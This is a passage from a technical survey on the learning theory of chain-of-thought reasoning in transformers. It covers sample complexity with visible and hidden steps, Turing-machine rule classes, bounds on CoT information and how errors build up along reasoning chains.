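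These results assume that a single rule generated all the training chains. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) extends the framework to chains from several reasoners.

### When the learner can find the rule

Having enough data doesn't help if finding a rule that fits it takes too long. When the steps are visible, a chain of $T$ tokens gives $T$ examples of which token follows a given text. An algorithm that can efficiently fit rules to such examples can also learn from chains.

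Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with linear thresholds. The rule computes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0. Each visible token gives one linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming solves thousands of these quickly.

When the steps are hidden, the weights also determine the unseen bits, so the conditions on the weights are no longer linear. Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn repeated thresholds from answers alone, assuming that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates (essentially TC0) are hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard ones in cryptography, such as that RSA encryption is hard to invert. They show that a single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can simulate such a circuit.

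Here, a number of examples proportional to $d^2$ is enough to learn chains of any length, even without the visible steps. The steps mainly reduce the computation needed.

### A class that can learn any program

A repeated threshold reads only the last $d$ bits, so it can't run a program that needs more memory than that. Joshi and colleagues looked for a class that can express every program, needs data in proportion to the program's length instead of its running time, and is easy to fit.

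Their solution is a class of Turing machines with $S$ states. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records one step of the machine. The rules differ only in the machine's table, which has $3S$ entries, one for each combination of a state and one of the three symbols the machine can read. Each entry specifies one of $S$ new states, one of two symbols to write and one of three moves, so it has $6S$ possible values, and there are $(6S)^{3S}$ rules.

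For 100 states, the formula for finite classes gives about 192,000 examples at $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

A learner that sees the steps only has to fill in the machine's table. For each token, it works out the machine's state and the symbol the machine read, then records what the machine did. The learned table can give a wrong answer only on a new prompt whose run uses an entry that never appeared in training. A direct calculation shows that about 11,000 examples are enough to reduce the average error to 1%.

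Attention comes in because the rule has to work out which symbol the machine reads. The method is much like Merrill and Sabharwal's, with one attention step to find the current cell $h$ and another to find the latest token that wrote to it, but it doesn't need their layer-norm hash. If token $j$ wrote to cell $h_j$, the score

$$-2(h - h_j)^2 - \frac1j$$

is highest for exactly that token, because the first term is 0 only for a matching cell and the second favours later tokens. Earlier theorists started from the transformer and made it imitate a machine, whereas Joshi and colleagues started from what makes programs learnable and arrived at attention.

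However, finding the current cell and reading its symbol are built into every rule in this class, so the learner only has to learn the table from the examples. A transformer also has to learn how to find and read the cell.

### Counting examples for a transformer

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, count the examples that a transformer needs. Their model has $L$ layers, $W$ trainable weights, ReLU feed-forward layers and hard attention. For prompts of $n$ tokens and chains of $T$ tokens, the number of examples needed in the worst case is between

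$$\frac{LW \log\big((n+T)W/L\big)}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{LW \log\big((n+T)W\big)}{\varepsilon},$$

up to constants and a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the upper bound.

The proof gets its upper bound from the trace shattering dimension. This is the largest number of prompts, each with a reference chain, for which the model can reproduce the reference chains on any chosen subset and deviate from them on all the others. The lower bound comes from the answer shattering dimension. This is the largest number of prompts on which the model can produce every pattern of final answers while writing the same steps before them, so that the steps give no information about the answers.

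Once we fix which positions hard attention selects and which ReLUs are active, the output is a polynomial in the weights. The upper bound comes from counting the possible combinations. Their number grows as a power of the text's length, and its logarithm gives the factor $\log(n+T)$.

This factor is necessary because a chain can serve as a lookup table. Suppose the model writes out all eight strings of three bits, and a number $s$ in its weights selects a row. If $s = 5$, the row is 101, and the answers to three different prompts are 1, 0 and 1. The model writes the same table for every $s$, so the visible steps don't help the learner find $s$. A table for ten prompts has 1,024 rows, so a longer chain lets a single weight determine more answers.

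This is consistent with the bounds without $T$, because those bounds depend on the VC dimension of the next-token rules, which for these transformers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For a model with a billion weights, lengthening the text from 1,000 to a million tokens raises the bound by only about 25%.

The upper bound holds for teacher forcing, here meaning any choice of weights that reproduces every training chain. The lower bound holds for every method, so no other way of using the chains can do much better in the worst case. But typical tasks need far fewer examples than the worst case. For three layers, a million weights, 1,000 tokens and 1% error, the formula gives about 6 billion examples, ignoring constants, while Feng and colleagues' three-layer models learned arithmetic almost perfectly from a million examples.

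Softmax attention isn't covered either. The best upper bound Yang and colleagues know for its VC dimension grows polynomially with the length of the text, not logarithmically.

### How much the steps reveal

The bounds so far treat all visible steps alike, although some steps reveal much more about the rule than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this directly. If $f$ is the true rule, the CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$ is

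$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h}\; -\ln \Pr\big[\,h \text{ and } f \text{ give the same steps and the same answer}\,\big],$$

where the minimum is over all rules $h$ that give wrong answers to more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Such a rule fits $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$, so $I(\varepsilon)$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula for finite classes:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)} .$$

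Suppose that every rule with more than 1% wrong answers also writes different steps on at least half of the prompts. Then $I(1\%)$ is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and learning takes about 69 times fewer examples than the formula with $\varepsilon$ gives. A matching lower bound shows that a learner needs at least about $\ln(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ examples.

There is no gain if the steps are unrelated to the answer, and one example is enough if each chain spells out the whole rule. Simulations by Altabaa and colleagues included finite automata whose chains list the states they pass through. They agreed closely with the theory, and the gain reached 100 to 1,000 times.

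Visible steps never hurt if some rule in the learner's class reproduces them. They can mislead if the class fits the answers but not the steps. In an extreme case, one rule gets every answer right, but no rule reproduces the steps on any example. A learner that tries to match whole chains then has no basis for choosing among the rules, and would do better to ignore the steps.

The measure also doesn't capture how hard it is to find the rule. In the hidden-bit parity task, the running products for the sets {1, 4, 6, 7} and {1, 4, 6, 8} agree on the first three steps and differ on the last one half the time. The answers alone also differ half the time, so $I$ is $\ln 2$ with or without the steps. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, about 68 examples determine the set either way. Yet gradient descent learned this task with the steps and failed without them, so the steps help only with optimisation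 in this case.

None of these theorems covers the optimiser. They assume that the learner finds a rule that fits the data, much as Hu and colleagues assume that pretraining finds the best weights.

### How errors build up along a chain

The theorems by Joshi and colleagues, and later theorems that build on them, already account for the build-up of errors, because they count a chain as wrong if any step is wrong. If we know only the error per step, the share of wrong chains depends on which prompts the mistakes occur on. In a chain of 100 steps that are each wrong on 1% of prompts, independent mistakes make about 63% of chains wrong. If the mistakes always occur on the same prompts, only 1% of chains are wrong, and if each step fails on a different 1% of prompts, every chain is wrong.

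The final answer also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose that at each step a correct chain goes wrong with probability 1%, and a wrong one recovers with some other probability:

| After a mistake | Chance per step of recovering | Wrong answers after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The chain never recovers | 0% | 63% |
| Running parity, where a second mistake cancels the first | 1% | 43% |
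| The model often corrects itself | 10% | 9% |

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of this build-up. In its setup, a fixed chain rule turns a question into a series of $K$ simpler questions, each of which may depend on the earlier questions and answers. For 7 × 26, the questions are 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42.

They split the model's error into a benefit and a cost. Let $f$ be the model's answers, $g$ the correct ones, $q_f$ the last question the model reaches from its own answers, and $q_g$ the last question it would reach from correct ones. For a loss $\ell$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

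$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q_f),\, g(x)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q_f),\, f(q_g)\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q_g),\, g(q_g)\big),$$

as long as correct answers along the way lead to the correct final answer.

The second term measures how well the model answers the last question given the correct earlier answers. CoT helps with this term. For example, a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition has never seen 7 × 26, but it has seen questions like the ones in the chain. Joshi and colleagues' framework doesn't cover this case, because its test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and it doesn't cover length generalization either.

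The first term is the error caused by reaching the wrong last question. In the example, if the model answers 15 instead of 14 to the first question, it continues with 150 and ends at 192 instead of 182, so an error of 1 grows to 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this cost can be as large as the loss allows, even if every answer the model gives is almost exactly right. This can happen if a tiny change in the input causes a jump in the model's answers, the loss or the chain rule. They therefore assume that changing a question by a distance $r$ changes the model's answer by at most $\phi r$, and that changing the earlier questions and answers by up to $r$ changes the next question by at most $\delta r$. (Here $\delta$ is no longer a probability.) If the model's answers are never more than $e$ from the correct ones, the last question is off by at most $\delta\,\alpha\,e$. When $\phi \ge 1$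 or $\delta \le 1$,

$$\alpha = 1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2} .$$

The table shows the result for $\delta = 1$, an error of $e = 0.01$ in each answer, and 100 answers before the last question:

| $\phi$ | Growth of the error | $\alpha$ | Largest error in the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Bounded | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Linear | 100 | 1 |
| 1.1 | Exponential | About 138,000 | About 1,378 |

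The first row resembles gradient descent on a regression prompt. In the worked example with one hidden weight, the distance halved at every step, so the errors could add up to at most twice the error of a single step.

If $\phi < 1$ but $\delta > 1$, the error can grow exponentially even when $\phi\delta$ is below 1. This happens if later questions build directly on earlier questions, because the model's stable answers then don't damp the error. Zhang and colleagues construct an example that reaches the bound exactly for every choice of $\phi$ and $\delta$.

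The bound uses the model's largest error on any question, not its average error. If answers are tokens that are either right or wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time still has $e = 1$, so the bound is not very informative about a 1% error rate. It works better for intermediate results that are numbers or vectors. The theory also assumes the chain rule is given, whereas a language model has to learn both which questions to ask and how to answer them.
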